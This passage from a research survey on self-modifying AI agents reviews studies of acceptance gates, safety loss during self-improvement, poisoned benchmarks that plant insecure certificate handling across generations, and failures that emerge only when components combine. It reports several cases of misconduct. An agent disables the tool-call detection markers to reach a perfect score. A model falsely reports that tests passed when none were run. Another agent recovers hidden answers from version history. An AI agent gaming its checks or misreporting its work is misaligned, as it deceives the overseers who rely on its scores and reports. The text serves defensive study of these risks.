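Their alternative, SEAL, compares each new program with the current one on hidden games that the agent neither chooses nor sees. It rejects programs that are clearly worse and tells the agent only whether it accepted the change. Average Breakout scores rose for all six models, for instance from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers also showed the agent the hidden scores, the results were worse for five models and the same for the sixth, although each average comes from only three runs.

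Those comparisons did not give every method the same number of proposals. A smaller trial with four models did:

| Gate | Average final score | Average loss from the best version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Agent's own tests, with the accepted version kept after a rejection | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Most of the benefit in this trial therefore came from keeping a good version when a new one failed, even when the agent wrote the tests. Hidden tests added a little more, but they can also be wrong. In one run, SEAL accepted a program whose hidden test score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its real performance had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8.

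Guo and colleagues also give a lower limit on the error rates of any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that good and harmful changes produce any particular result. The false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate then add up to at least 1 − V. If V is 0.2, at least one of those rates must be 40% or more.

### Whether fixing one failure is good evidence

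Agents often propose a change in response to a specific failure, but later success on that task may not be enough reason to accept the change. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examines what can be inferred from such a repair. The Darwin Gödel Machine often picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random and bases a change on it. If that feedback directs the change, the modified agent, or child, should solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

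In public logs of 145 such changes, the child solved the chosen task 12 times, when 16.4 would be expected if the choice made no difference. The analysis had about an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points, but it could have missed a small one. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical change fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six others. In simulations where changes varied as much as the real ones but had no effect on average, selection alone produced a best score of about 51%, close to the actual 50%. Selection could therefore explain the system's progress, but the simulations do not prove that it does.

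Feedback had a clearer effect in a controlled experiment where a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. When the original instructions were sound, 14 of 27 revised versions (52%) solved the question they had been shown, compared with a 27% success rate on the parent's other failed questions. But on average the versions fixed about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers, so their overall scores fell by 19 percentage points. A gate that reran only the failed question would have accepted 14 versions, while only four of the 27 scored above their parent.

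Many of the broken answers were in the wrong format or ran past the length limit, and more lenient scoring reduced the average loss to about 10 points. When the original instructions contained planted errors, the revised versions gained 5.4 points on average, probably because correcting one bad instruction could fix many answers at once.

A second experiment prevented the agents from changing the rules about the final answer and used 240 new questions that played no part in editing or selection. Seeing the failed question instead of a similar one made Qwen3-4B 20 percentage points more likely to fix it. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was seven points and could have been due to chance. On the new questions, revising sound instructions brought Qwen3-4B no gain on average, while revising instructions with a planted error brought gains of between 2.2 and 4.4 points.

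Rong He also tested a gate that allowed up to three attempts at a new version and kept the first that did no worse than its parent on a separate set of 180 questions. When Phi-4-mini rewrote all of its instructions, the gate reduced the share of the parent's correct answers that became wrong from 14.0% to 9.6%. The gate discarded some bad versions, but those it kept could still fail on questions the parent had answered correctly.

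## What goes wrong when changes are selected for passing the test?

A gate's tests help determine what later agents are like. If a few proposals exploit a gap in a test, they pass more often than real improvements do, so they make up a larger share of accepted changes than of proposals.

Suppose the invented company's agents propose 1,000 changes. Fifty are real improvements, and 60% of those pass. Ten exploit a gap in the test and always pass. The other 940 are useless, but 2% of them pass by luck. The gate accepts 30 real improvements, about 19 useless changes and all 10 exploits, so exploits go from 1% of the proposals to 17% of the accepted changes. Raising the pass mark increases that share. If only 30% of the real improvements and 0.1% of the useless changes now pass, exploits make up nearly 40% of the accepted changes, because all 10 still pass.

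Inheritance adds to the effect. If agents with an exploit become parents 1.5 times as often as other agents and always pass it on, their share of each new generation grows from 1% to about 57% in 12 generations.

Fresh tasks can expose a change that passed by luck, but not an exploit if they have the same gap.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the goal of stopping its agents from making up tool calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call as plain text when its context grew long. In one case it reported that six database tests had passed, although it had run none.

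To measure progress, they made the harness write markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding imitation and, if it did, another for using tools consistently.

One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the markers with a different record of tool use, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector no longer recognised them. Another agent actually removed some of the invented calls but scored lower, at 1.67. A gate that kept only the highest scorer would have kept the first agent and discarded the second.

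A comment in the altered code describes the change as a move to a structured format, so it may have been clumsy tidying rather than deliberate cheating, but selection favours such a change either way. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they left the code visible. Hiding it did not fully prevent the cheating, because the agents could still edit the log that the detector read.

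### Safety lost when nobody attacks

A change can also weaken behaviour that the test doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). They call these losses misevolution. In most of their experiments, nobody attacked the agents while they were changing. The researchers measured safety by giving the agents harmful requests or risky jobs.

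The clearest before-and-after figures come from requests for harmful code:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its context, it became much more willing to write harmful code. The fix was to instruct the agent to treat memories as references and decide each case independently.

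In the workflow experiment, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a sequence of steps that solved more programming exercises. The best sequence made three separate attempts and then combined them. The combining step favored detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. Adding a safety reminder to that step recovered only a small part of the lost safety. Programming exercises don't reward an agent for refusing anything, so selecting for higher scores did nothing to preserve refusals.

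Models that changed their own weights lost safety gradually. Models that invented coding problems and trained on them became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level. A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

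Memory can change behaviour more abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, an agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Its rate of unsafe answers, stable until then, rose sharply at round 60. Shao and colleagues also tested 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a short history of past actions and ratings. Leading models repeated what had earned good ratings, even though it harmed the user or the business, in 71.8% of cases on average. The rate fell to 51.4% when they were told to treat the history as a reference, and to zero when they were given no history. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the figures don't measure how often agents would encounter such misleading patterns.

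In the tool experiment, an agent first did a harmless job that might lead it to write a new tool. It then received a similar job with a hidden risk, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of these cases on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The experiment has no earlier figure for comparison, so it shows that the agents were careless but not that they had become less safe.

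In another tool experiment, Shao and colleagues planted malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. Explicitly instructing it to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

The models in these experiments are now old, but Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues as further evidence that accumulated experience can weaken safety. All the fixes that Shao and colleagues tried helped, but none fully restored the agents. A company that wants to keep a safety behaviour therefore has to test for it directly after each change.

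### Thompson's compiler

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a fault can survive in a program that helps build its own successors. A compiler translates human-written source code into a program a machine can run, and programmers often use one version of a compiler to build the next. Thompson's altered compiler added a secret way in when it compiled the login program. It also inserted the code for both behaviors when it compiled a clean copy of the compiler's own source code. Someone could then read all the source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

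Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether self-modifying coding agents could carry a fault forward in a similar way. In their setup, an attacker supplies the benchmark that the agents use to improve themselves but cannot directly change the agents' code or the model. The attack succeeds if later versions write insecure code on ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark.

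They tested three systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) mostly rewrites its own instructions, and a committee of three language models reviews each proposal. Hyperagents also works by rewriting instructions.

Each system improved itself on either a poisoned or a clean set of programming tasks that involved secure connections. On the poisoned set, an agent could pass every task only by turning off certificate checking. The clean set was the same except that normal, secure code worked. After four to 12 generations, Roesner and Kohno gave the evolved agents 10 new tasks, three times each. These tasks used ordinary public addresses and gave no reason to turn off certificate checking.

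| System and model | Insecure solutions after poisoned tasks | Insecure solutions after clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not reported |
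| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |

The evolved agents also wrote insecure code when the connection was a minor part of a larger job, such as installing a package. Their code was insecure in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS, the standard protocol for secure web connections, and in 10 to 15 when only the web address showed that the connection used HTTPS. The original agents wrote no insecure code in either case.

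Some of the instructions that caused this looked reasonable. In the SICA run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evolved instruction was to provide a way to turn off certificate checking "when needed", but the agent turned it off on every new task. A reviewer who read only the instruction could have missed the problem.

### Where the attack failed

The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack. Its prompt asks for improvements to general coding ability and discourages fixes for particular tasks. In early trials, the system produced none of the tools the attack needed, so Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt to encourage tools that generate reusable code. An attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have made that change. The results for the altered system therefore show what can happen once an agent writes such tools, not that the published version is vulnerable. SICA and Hyperagents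 needed no prompt changes.

The choice of model also affected the results. In one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b wrote, but never used, a tool that produced insecure code by default. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that handled certificate errors safely or disabled certificate checking only on request. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code every time in SICA and Hyperagents. Switching to a more careful model is therefore not a reliable defence unless the whole system is tested again.

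Most of the other faults that Roesner and Kohno first tried did not spread well. They later had partial success with a fault that disables the signature check on login data, which lets an attacker forge the data. The evolved agents wrote insecure code in 43 of 48 solutions for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 15 of 48 for SICA and 35 of 48 for Hyperagents.

Every task in their poisoned benchmarks pushed towards the same fault, and they ran each condition only once or twice. It is unclear whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of ordinary ones would have the same effect. The pressure can also arise without an attacker. If the invented company's own test servers lack trusted certificates, agents may score better on its tests by turning off the certificate check.

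### Reviewers under the same pressure

SICA's three-reviewer committee approved the harmful instructions. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers endorsed making the change "universal and unconditional". They raised objections about complexity and testing, but none about security. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed turning off the check only when necessary. The committee only asked it to simplify the guidance, and the unconditional version remained.

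Reviewers that use the same model may miss the same problems, but the committee also had no instruction to consider security. Roesner and Kohno therefore added a security reviewer, based on Qwen3.5-397B, and instructed it to veto any proposal that raised security concerns. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change, reasoning that it applied only to test environments, where strict checking would make the agent fail. Half of the new solutions were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer objected that the proposal traded security for a better score, and all the new solutions were safe.

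This single experiment suggests that a security reviewer can help but can also accept reasoning based on the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno propose a veto that the system enforces automatically, regardless of the benchmark score. Ordinary security scanners could also catch this fault easily, because a line that turns off certificate checking is a familiar pattern. Subtler faults would be harder to find. Human review may help with losses like those Shao and colleagues measured. Roesner and Kohno quote a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which found that even limited supervision by simulated humans substantially reduced the decline in safety.

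### Why clean tests did not remove the fault

An operator who discovers that a benchmark is poisoned might replace it and let the agents continue to improve. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one affected agent from each system, for four to ten more generations.

| Benchmark for further improvement | Altered Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark, as a control | 29 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
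| Its clean version | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this fault | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean tasks gave no advantage to agents without the fault, so only an unrelated edit could remove it by chance. If each generation had a 2% chance of such an edit, the fault would have about an 82% chance of surviving ten generations.

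The general security benchmark failed because its added task did not mention HTTPS or show an address. Without those cues, the agent often did not use the tool or instruction that produced the insecure code. It passed about half the time, which created little pressure to change, and these passes did not carry over to new tasks that mentioned secure connections.

Only the last benchmark made a large difference, and its designers already knew the fault and its trigger. Even then, the repair was often incomplete. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine gained a safe tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes used it. SICA changed its instruction so that it turned off checking only for tasks that explicitly involved untrusted certificates. Hyperagents deleted the instruction entirely.

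Unlike Thompson's fault, which was absent from the source code, these faults were visible in the agents' tools and instructions. An operator who found one could delete it by hand or restore an earlier version. The experiments show that more testing is a poor substitute for finding the fault.

### Agents that can change their own evaluator

In the cases so far, the agents could not change how their work was scored. An agent that can edit the scoring code can make it report a perfect result, which is easier than improving. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used an AI auditor to look for changes that distort results or break other integrity rules. It flagged some in published runs of all five systems they examined, but these flags are a model's judgements, not confirmed cases.

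Keeping the scoring code out of the agent's reach is necessary, but the evaluator also depends on logs, test files and reference answers. The markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine show what can happen when an agent controls the logs. Roesner and Kohno found that Hyperagents removed the hidden tests and answers from the agent's working folder but left them in the folder's version history, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered them in early trials. The answers to the poisoned tasks contained the fault, so finding them made the model more susceptible to the attack. Roesner and Kohno removed the history before their main experiments.

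Some systems also need to update their evaluators, such as when old tests become too easy. Pu and colleagues warn that a higher score may then reflect a change in what the evaluator measures. An operator can check by keeping the old evaluator and scoring both the old and new agents with both evaluators. Suppose the old agent scored 60% under the old evaluator and the new agent scores 80% under the new one. If the new agent scores 61% under the old evaluator and the old agent scores 79% under the new one, nearly all of the gain comes from the change of evaluator.

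This comparison does not show which evaluator is right. Agents can also write bad evaluators without trying to cheat. *GDPevo* (2026), which describes a benchmark for agents that learn business tasks, warns that when one agent creates the tasks, answers and graders in the same context, all three may contain the same mistakes.

### Altering tasks to expose shortcuts

If all the tasks in a benchmark share a regularity that real jobs lack, an agent can exploit it even on held-out tasks. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a benchmark-wide shortcut. For example, an agent might learn to look for a table's units in the line just above it, because they nearly always appear there in one collection of documents. New questions about the same documents would not expose the habit.

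The CHASE method changes how the benchmark presents its tasks while leaving the questions and correct answers the same. It might rearrange documents or reformat search results. A model called the Proposer edits the harness, and another called the Challenger looks for a change in presentation that makes any improvement from the edit disappear.

CHASE compares gains instead of scores, because the new presentation may be harder for every agent. Let G be the evolved harness's score minus the original harness's score on the ordinary benchmark, and let Gₐ be the same difference on the altered one. The loss is

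Δ = G − Gₐ.

If an agent improves from 60% to 70% on the ordinary tasks but only from 55% to 57% on the altered ones, it loses 8 of its 10 points of improvement. Programmed checks confirm that the alteration has not changed the task itself, and the system then repeats the comparison on fresh tasks. If the loss is still large enough, the system adds the altered benchmark to an archive, and later harnesses must keep their gains on every benchmark in it.

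In an experiment with questions about US Treasury documents, the first evolved harness scored 8.2 points higher than the original on 49 questions. When the Challenger changed the format of the search results, the harness scored 5.1 points lower than the original. CHASE rejected it and all the second-round proposals. In the third round, CHASE found a harness that had a smaller gain of 4.1 points but met its limit on losses.

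The strongest evidence comes from 208 synthetic accounting tasks. Zhu and colleagues had built shortcuts into these tasks, so they could remove them and see how much real ability was left. They compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a method that already checks its changes on held-out tasks:

| Harness | Score with shortcuts | Score without shortcuts | Gain with shortcuts | Gain without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
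| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | 11.7 points | 3.0 points |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | 5.3 points | 23.1 points |

A company that looked only at the ordinary benchmark would have chosen HarnessEvolve, but HarnessEvolve's harness solved fewer than half as many tasks as CHASE's once the shortcuts were gone.

The evidence from real tasks is weaker. On SWE-bench Pro, changing the format of issues and tool results cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points, while CHASE's fell only from 11.4 to 10.5. But the comparison used just 21 tasks, with five attempts each, so the uncertainty is large. On the final 76 Treasury questions, the two methods scored within about one point of each other on both the ordinary and altered versions.

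Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the gain could come from shortcuts. Even in the simplest case, where the archive already contains a benchmark with every shortcut removed, the limit is the largest loss measured on n final tasks plus a margin of

√(8 ln(4m/α)/n),

where m is the number of benchmark versions in the archive and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − α/2. With two versions, 76 tasks and α = 0.05, the margin is about 73 percentage points, so the guarantee says almost nothing. Reducing it to five points would take about 16,000 tasks. In practice, the method is more useful for finding shortcuts than for proving that none remain.

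The Challenger could probably have exposed the problem in Roesner and Kohno's poisoned tasks by giving the test servers trusted certificates. The original agent would then have passed as well, and the evolved agent's advantage would have disappeared.

The invented company's agent is harder to catch, because its certificate instruction never raised its test score, so there is no gain for an altered test to remove. A test with a forged server would reveal the fault, but CHASE's checks would reject that alteration because it changes the correct answer to refusing the connection. Someone has to add the refusal to the specification and write a test for it.

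## Can changes that each pass every check still harm the system together?

Even if the company adds that refusal to its specification, writes the test, and from then on keeps only changes that pass, its agents can still do harm. The gate tests each change separately, and some harms arise only from several changes combined. For example, the two skills described earlier together let an agent install code from an internal mirror without checking the mirror's identity.

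*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that designing the parts more carefully cannot rule out such cases. Suppose one agent has access to customer records and another can send data outside. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. A diagram that links capabilities only two at a time cannot represent this. With an arrow from each capability to "leak", it would wrongly show each agent as unsafe on its own, and without those arrows it would wrongly show the pair as safe.

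*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that exchange messages. It calls an agent safe in isolation if the agent never requests a dangerous program, whatever its input. It then constructs two families of such agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, in which αᵢ and βⱼ together request a dangerous program exactly when i = j. Someone who has watched α₇ work safely with β₁ to β₆ therefore cannot tell from those tests how it will behave with β₇.

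These are deliberate constructions, so they cannot tell an operator how often ordinary changes clash.

### Rules that accumulate inside one agent

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for clashes between changes that nobody had designed to be harmful. They used established methods to update the memory, prompts, skills and tools of an agent running on the small model Qwen3-32B. They then ran the agent with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. A pair counted as a clash only if the agent stayed safe and useful with neither update and with each one alone. In their illustration, an update to the prompt adds Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts in the agent's memory, and an update to the memory adds a new account. Together, the updates give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to use.

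| Benchmark | Acceptable pairs tested | Unsafe together | Acceptable triples tested | Unsafe only as a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The rates depend heavily on which updates the researchers combined. Agent Security Bench covers many unrelated areas, so most of its pairs probably had little chance to interact. The triples are more worrying for anyone designing a gate, because each update and each pair within them had passed.

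Accepted changes can also make an agent less capable. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that write rules for themselves while they work. When an agent's scores stall or drop, the harness posts a notice, and the agent can write a rule meant to prevent the problem. The rule goes into a workspace outside the agent's context, and the agent cannot edit the gate or the saved test cases.

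To decide whether the rule stays, the harness replays up to three saved sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent had done well on at least one measure. All scores run from 0 to 1. The gate accepts the rule if

- the score it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, and
- no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

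If the harness cannot replay sessions, it monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the original failure stops or happens less often. This fallback does not check the rule against protected sessions, so it cannot detect damage the rule causes elsewhere.

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, each with and without the harness, for 16 pairs of runs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those (55%), the rule fixed its target but damaged something that had worked before. A gate that reran only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Replay also led to about 420 acceptances, so these harmful repairs made up roughly a quarter of the proposals decided by replay.

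The true share could be higher or lower. If a rule harms one session in ten, five replayed sessions will show no harm 59% of the time. But agents also behave differently from run to run, and Tayebati and colleagues did not check how often a second replay would give the same result, so some of the apparent damage may have been due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the gate helped. Average scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. The larger of those two improvements was from 0.669 to 0.701. The study did not include a comparison in which agents keep every rule they write, with only a later check on the whole rule set. Without it, we cannot tell whether the small gains came from rejecting bad rules or from letting agents write rules at all.

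In one configuration, the accepted rules seem to have become harmful as a group. As GPT-5.6 Luna worked through AppWorld, a set of 168 long jobs that use everyday applications, its active rules grew from an average of 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Its advantage over the same model without the harness fell from +0.017 to +0.009, then +0.006, and finally −0.016. The text it processed per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the model without the harness. The data fit two explanations equally: the rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the model to use well.

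This is weak evidence for a general law. Tayebati and colleagues had figures by quarter for five configurations, and three of them improved over time. The decline had a p-value of 0.022, but if none of the five had a real trend, at least one would show a trend that strong about 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 to 47 rules on the same jobs without a clear decline.

The harness had a second check meant for this situation, which replayed all the saved cases with the whole rule set and compared each result with the score recorded when the case was saved. This design is sound because a check that compares each version only with the previous one can let small losses add up. Ten changes that each lower the score by 0.04 would all pass a limit of 0.05, and together they would lower it by 0.4. But the second check looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, and the decline was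 a smaller loss spread over many jobs. The check also covered only sessions saved because something had gone wrong, and replaying an old session may not reproduce the search through 70 rules that a live agent has to do.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, found a clearer rise and fall in performance. Their agent turned its past work on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, into written skills, all of which it kept. Its success rate peaked in the third of five rounds and ended only two points above its first-round level. Some of the skills were harmful on their own, so combinations of skills explain only part of the decline.

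Their remedy adds a second gate after the one for individual skills. It starts from an empty set, repeatedly adds the skill that most improves measured performance alongside those already chosen, and stops when no remaining skill helps. With both gates, the agent improved in every round and reached 72%, 10 points above the best round without gates, using about a fifth as many skills. The experiment's largest group of tasks had only 50, so 10 points is about five tasks. Still, the second gate tests whether the agent is better off with a skill, not only whether the skill is harmless, and this also limits how fast the collection grows. Growth can be quick without such a limit. *SkillZip* (2026) measured skills that had become about five times as long after five rounds of updates, although each update may have been useful when the agent made it.

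### Retries against a shared service

Changes in different agents can conflict even if the agents never communicate, because the agents share services. Suppose each of the company's 1,000 agents sends one request a minute to an internal database that can handle 1,500 a minute. Some requests fail, so one agent adds a rule to retry failed requests up to three times. If 10% of requests fail independently, the rule cuts the agent's failure rate from 10% to 0.01% and adds only 11% to its requests. The change would pass any reasonable gate, and other agents would have reason to copy it.

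Suppose all 1,000 agents have the rule and the database stops answering. Each agent sends its request four times, so the database receives 4,000 requests instead of 1,000 just when it can handle the fewest.

The overload can continue after the original fault has gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave a common framework for failures in which a system gets stuck in a bad state like this. They describe these failures as much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Suppose agents retry after a minute without an answer and the database works through its queue in order. If an outage of a few minutes leaves more than 1,500 requests waiting, each new request waits over a minute and the agent sends it again. At least 2,000 requests now arrive every minute, so the queue grows, and the longer wait causes more retries, up to 4,000 a minute.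 The database spends much of its time on duplicates and on requests whose senders have given up.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to parts that disturb one another as each restores its own normal state. For example, an agent retries requests to finish its job, which adds to the queue a database is clearing. In the paper's simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. A short surge did no lasting damage, but a longer one led to retries that kept the server overloaded after demand had returned to normal.

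In the company's case, whether this can happen depends on how many agents have adopted the rule. If x agents retry, the database receives at most 1,000 + 3x requests a minute, which stays within its capacity until x reaches 167. The 167th agent makes exactly the same change as the first, so a gate that checks only the change has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. Testing the rule on 100 agents would not reveal the problem either.

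Such failures are a known cause of serious outages. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 cases at 11 organisations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures, and the longest lasted over three days. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable failures. But *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, describes them as rare and says ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures.

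The well-known remedies are to have agents wait longer after each failed attempt or to have the server answer first-time requests before retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer the second, which can remove the failure without the added delay. It also suits self-modifying agents better, because an agent could later delete a waiting rule from its own instructions but cannot edit the server.

### Budgets and permissions that multiply

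A limit on each agent fails in a similar way when the number of agents can grow. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent with a limit of 100 units produces two successors that can together spend 200. If every successor produces two more with the same limit, the tenth generation has 1,024 agents that can together spend 102,400 units. This can happen without any agent exceeding its limit or any code change being harmful.

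The same happens to limits on how many agents may act at once. If the original agent had one slot for running payments, its two successors have two between them. Even replacing one agent with a new version can briefly double its authority. If the system activates the new version and crashes before shutting down the old one, both can make payments.

An operator can prevent all of this by counting across the whole population, as the external ledger does. Permissions that complement each other are harder to handle. Zhu and Wang describe one successor that can still read sensitive data and another that can still send data to outside destinations. Neither has more permissions than its parent had. If they later coordinate, they may transfer data in a way nobody authorised, and adding up their permissions would not reveal it. Someone has to specify which complete actions the population may take,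 including what data goes where and for what purpose.

### A mix that shifts although no agent changes

A population of agents can also get worse while every agent behaves exactly as before, because the proportions of different kinds of agent change.

Suppose 90% of the agents break a rule in 0.1% of their jobs and the other 10% break it in 2%. The company requires an average of at most 0.5%. The population meets this comfortably, at

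0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

Now suppose the less careful agents leave 1.5 times as many descendants, perhaps because skipping the rule saves time and raises their scores. Suppose also that all descendants behave like their parents.

| Generation | Share of less careful agents | Average violation rate | Violations in 20,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 0.29% | 58 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.37% | 74 |
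| 2 | 20.0% | 0.48% | 96 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.62% | 124 |
| 10 | 86.5% | 1.74% | 349 |

The average passes the ceiling in the third generation. Retesting any agent would give the same result, and comparing each child with its parent would show no difference.

Evolutionary biologists describe this effect with the Price equation. When children behave like their parents, the average changes in each generation by

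Cov(w, v)/w̄,

where v is an agent's violation rate, w is the number of its descendants, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when agents that break the rule more often also leave more descendants. In the first generation, it is 0.0855 percentage points and w̄ is 1.05, which gives the rise of about 0.08 points in the table. An operator can therefore get an early warning by checking whether violations and reproduction go together, before the average has moved far.

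A stricter gate for individual agents would help if it could identify the less careful ones, but an agent that breaks the rule in 2% of jobs has about a 30% chance of passing 60 tests without a violation. Monitoring the population also takes a lot of data. A random sample of 1,000 jobs would contain, on average, about three violations at the start and six in the third generation. Even if the rate had not changed, such a sample would contain six or more about 7% of the time. With 5,000 jobs, the averages are about 15 and 31, which are much easier to tell apart.

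The calculation assumes that the company lets its best scorers reproduce freely. The company could instead cap the share of new agents that descend from any one lineage, but this would also slow the spread of real improvements. Counting violations against an agent's score would address the cause more directly, if the company can detect them.

### What tests of the whole population can catch

Whole-population tests are most useful for harms that depend on totals. To find the retry problem, an operator needs to know only how many requests each agent sends after a failure and how fast the database handles them, so a few lines of code can stand in for each agent in a simulation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues wrote a small language for such simulations. Similar models can show how budgets multiply or how the mix of agents will shift if present trends continue. A model can reveal a problem only if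 someone thought to include the relevant service, limit or rule.

Testing for harms that depend on what agents write usually requires running the real models. Simulating one day of the invented company's work then means running 20,000 jobs, which costs about as much as the real work. The arrangement of the agents also matters. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which models speak can greatly change a group's decision, and that early judgements can spread whether or not they are right. A test that uses a different order may therefore miss a failure. The paper also calls the arrangement the primary determinant of safety, which seems too strong, because in *Mind Viruses*, models placed in the same arrangement differed greatly in whether they passed on a harmful text.

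The number of combinations also limits what testing can cover. Among 70 rules there are 2,415 pairs, 54,740 triples and about 10²¹ possible subsets. Testing all the rules together takes only one run per task, but it doesn't rule out harmful combinations, because an agent that looks up rules as needed uses a different subset for each job. If each rule matters in 5% of jobs, independently of the others, 300 random jobs have about a 53% chance of involving a particular pair at least once and under a 4% chance of involving a particular triple.

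Combinations of different types of components multiply in the same way. With 20 versions each of an agent's memories, instructions and tools, there are 9,200 combinations of versions from at least two of the three types. By Zhang, Liu and colleagues' formula, one new tool adds 440 more. Shang and colleagues' second gate received up to 15 candidate skills in a round, which can form 32,768 possible sets. Building the set one skill at a time needs at most 120 measurements of joint performance, but it can miss two skills that help only together.

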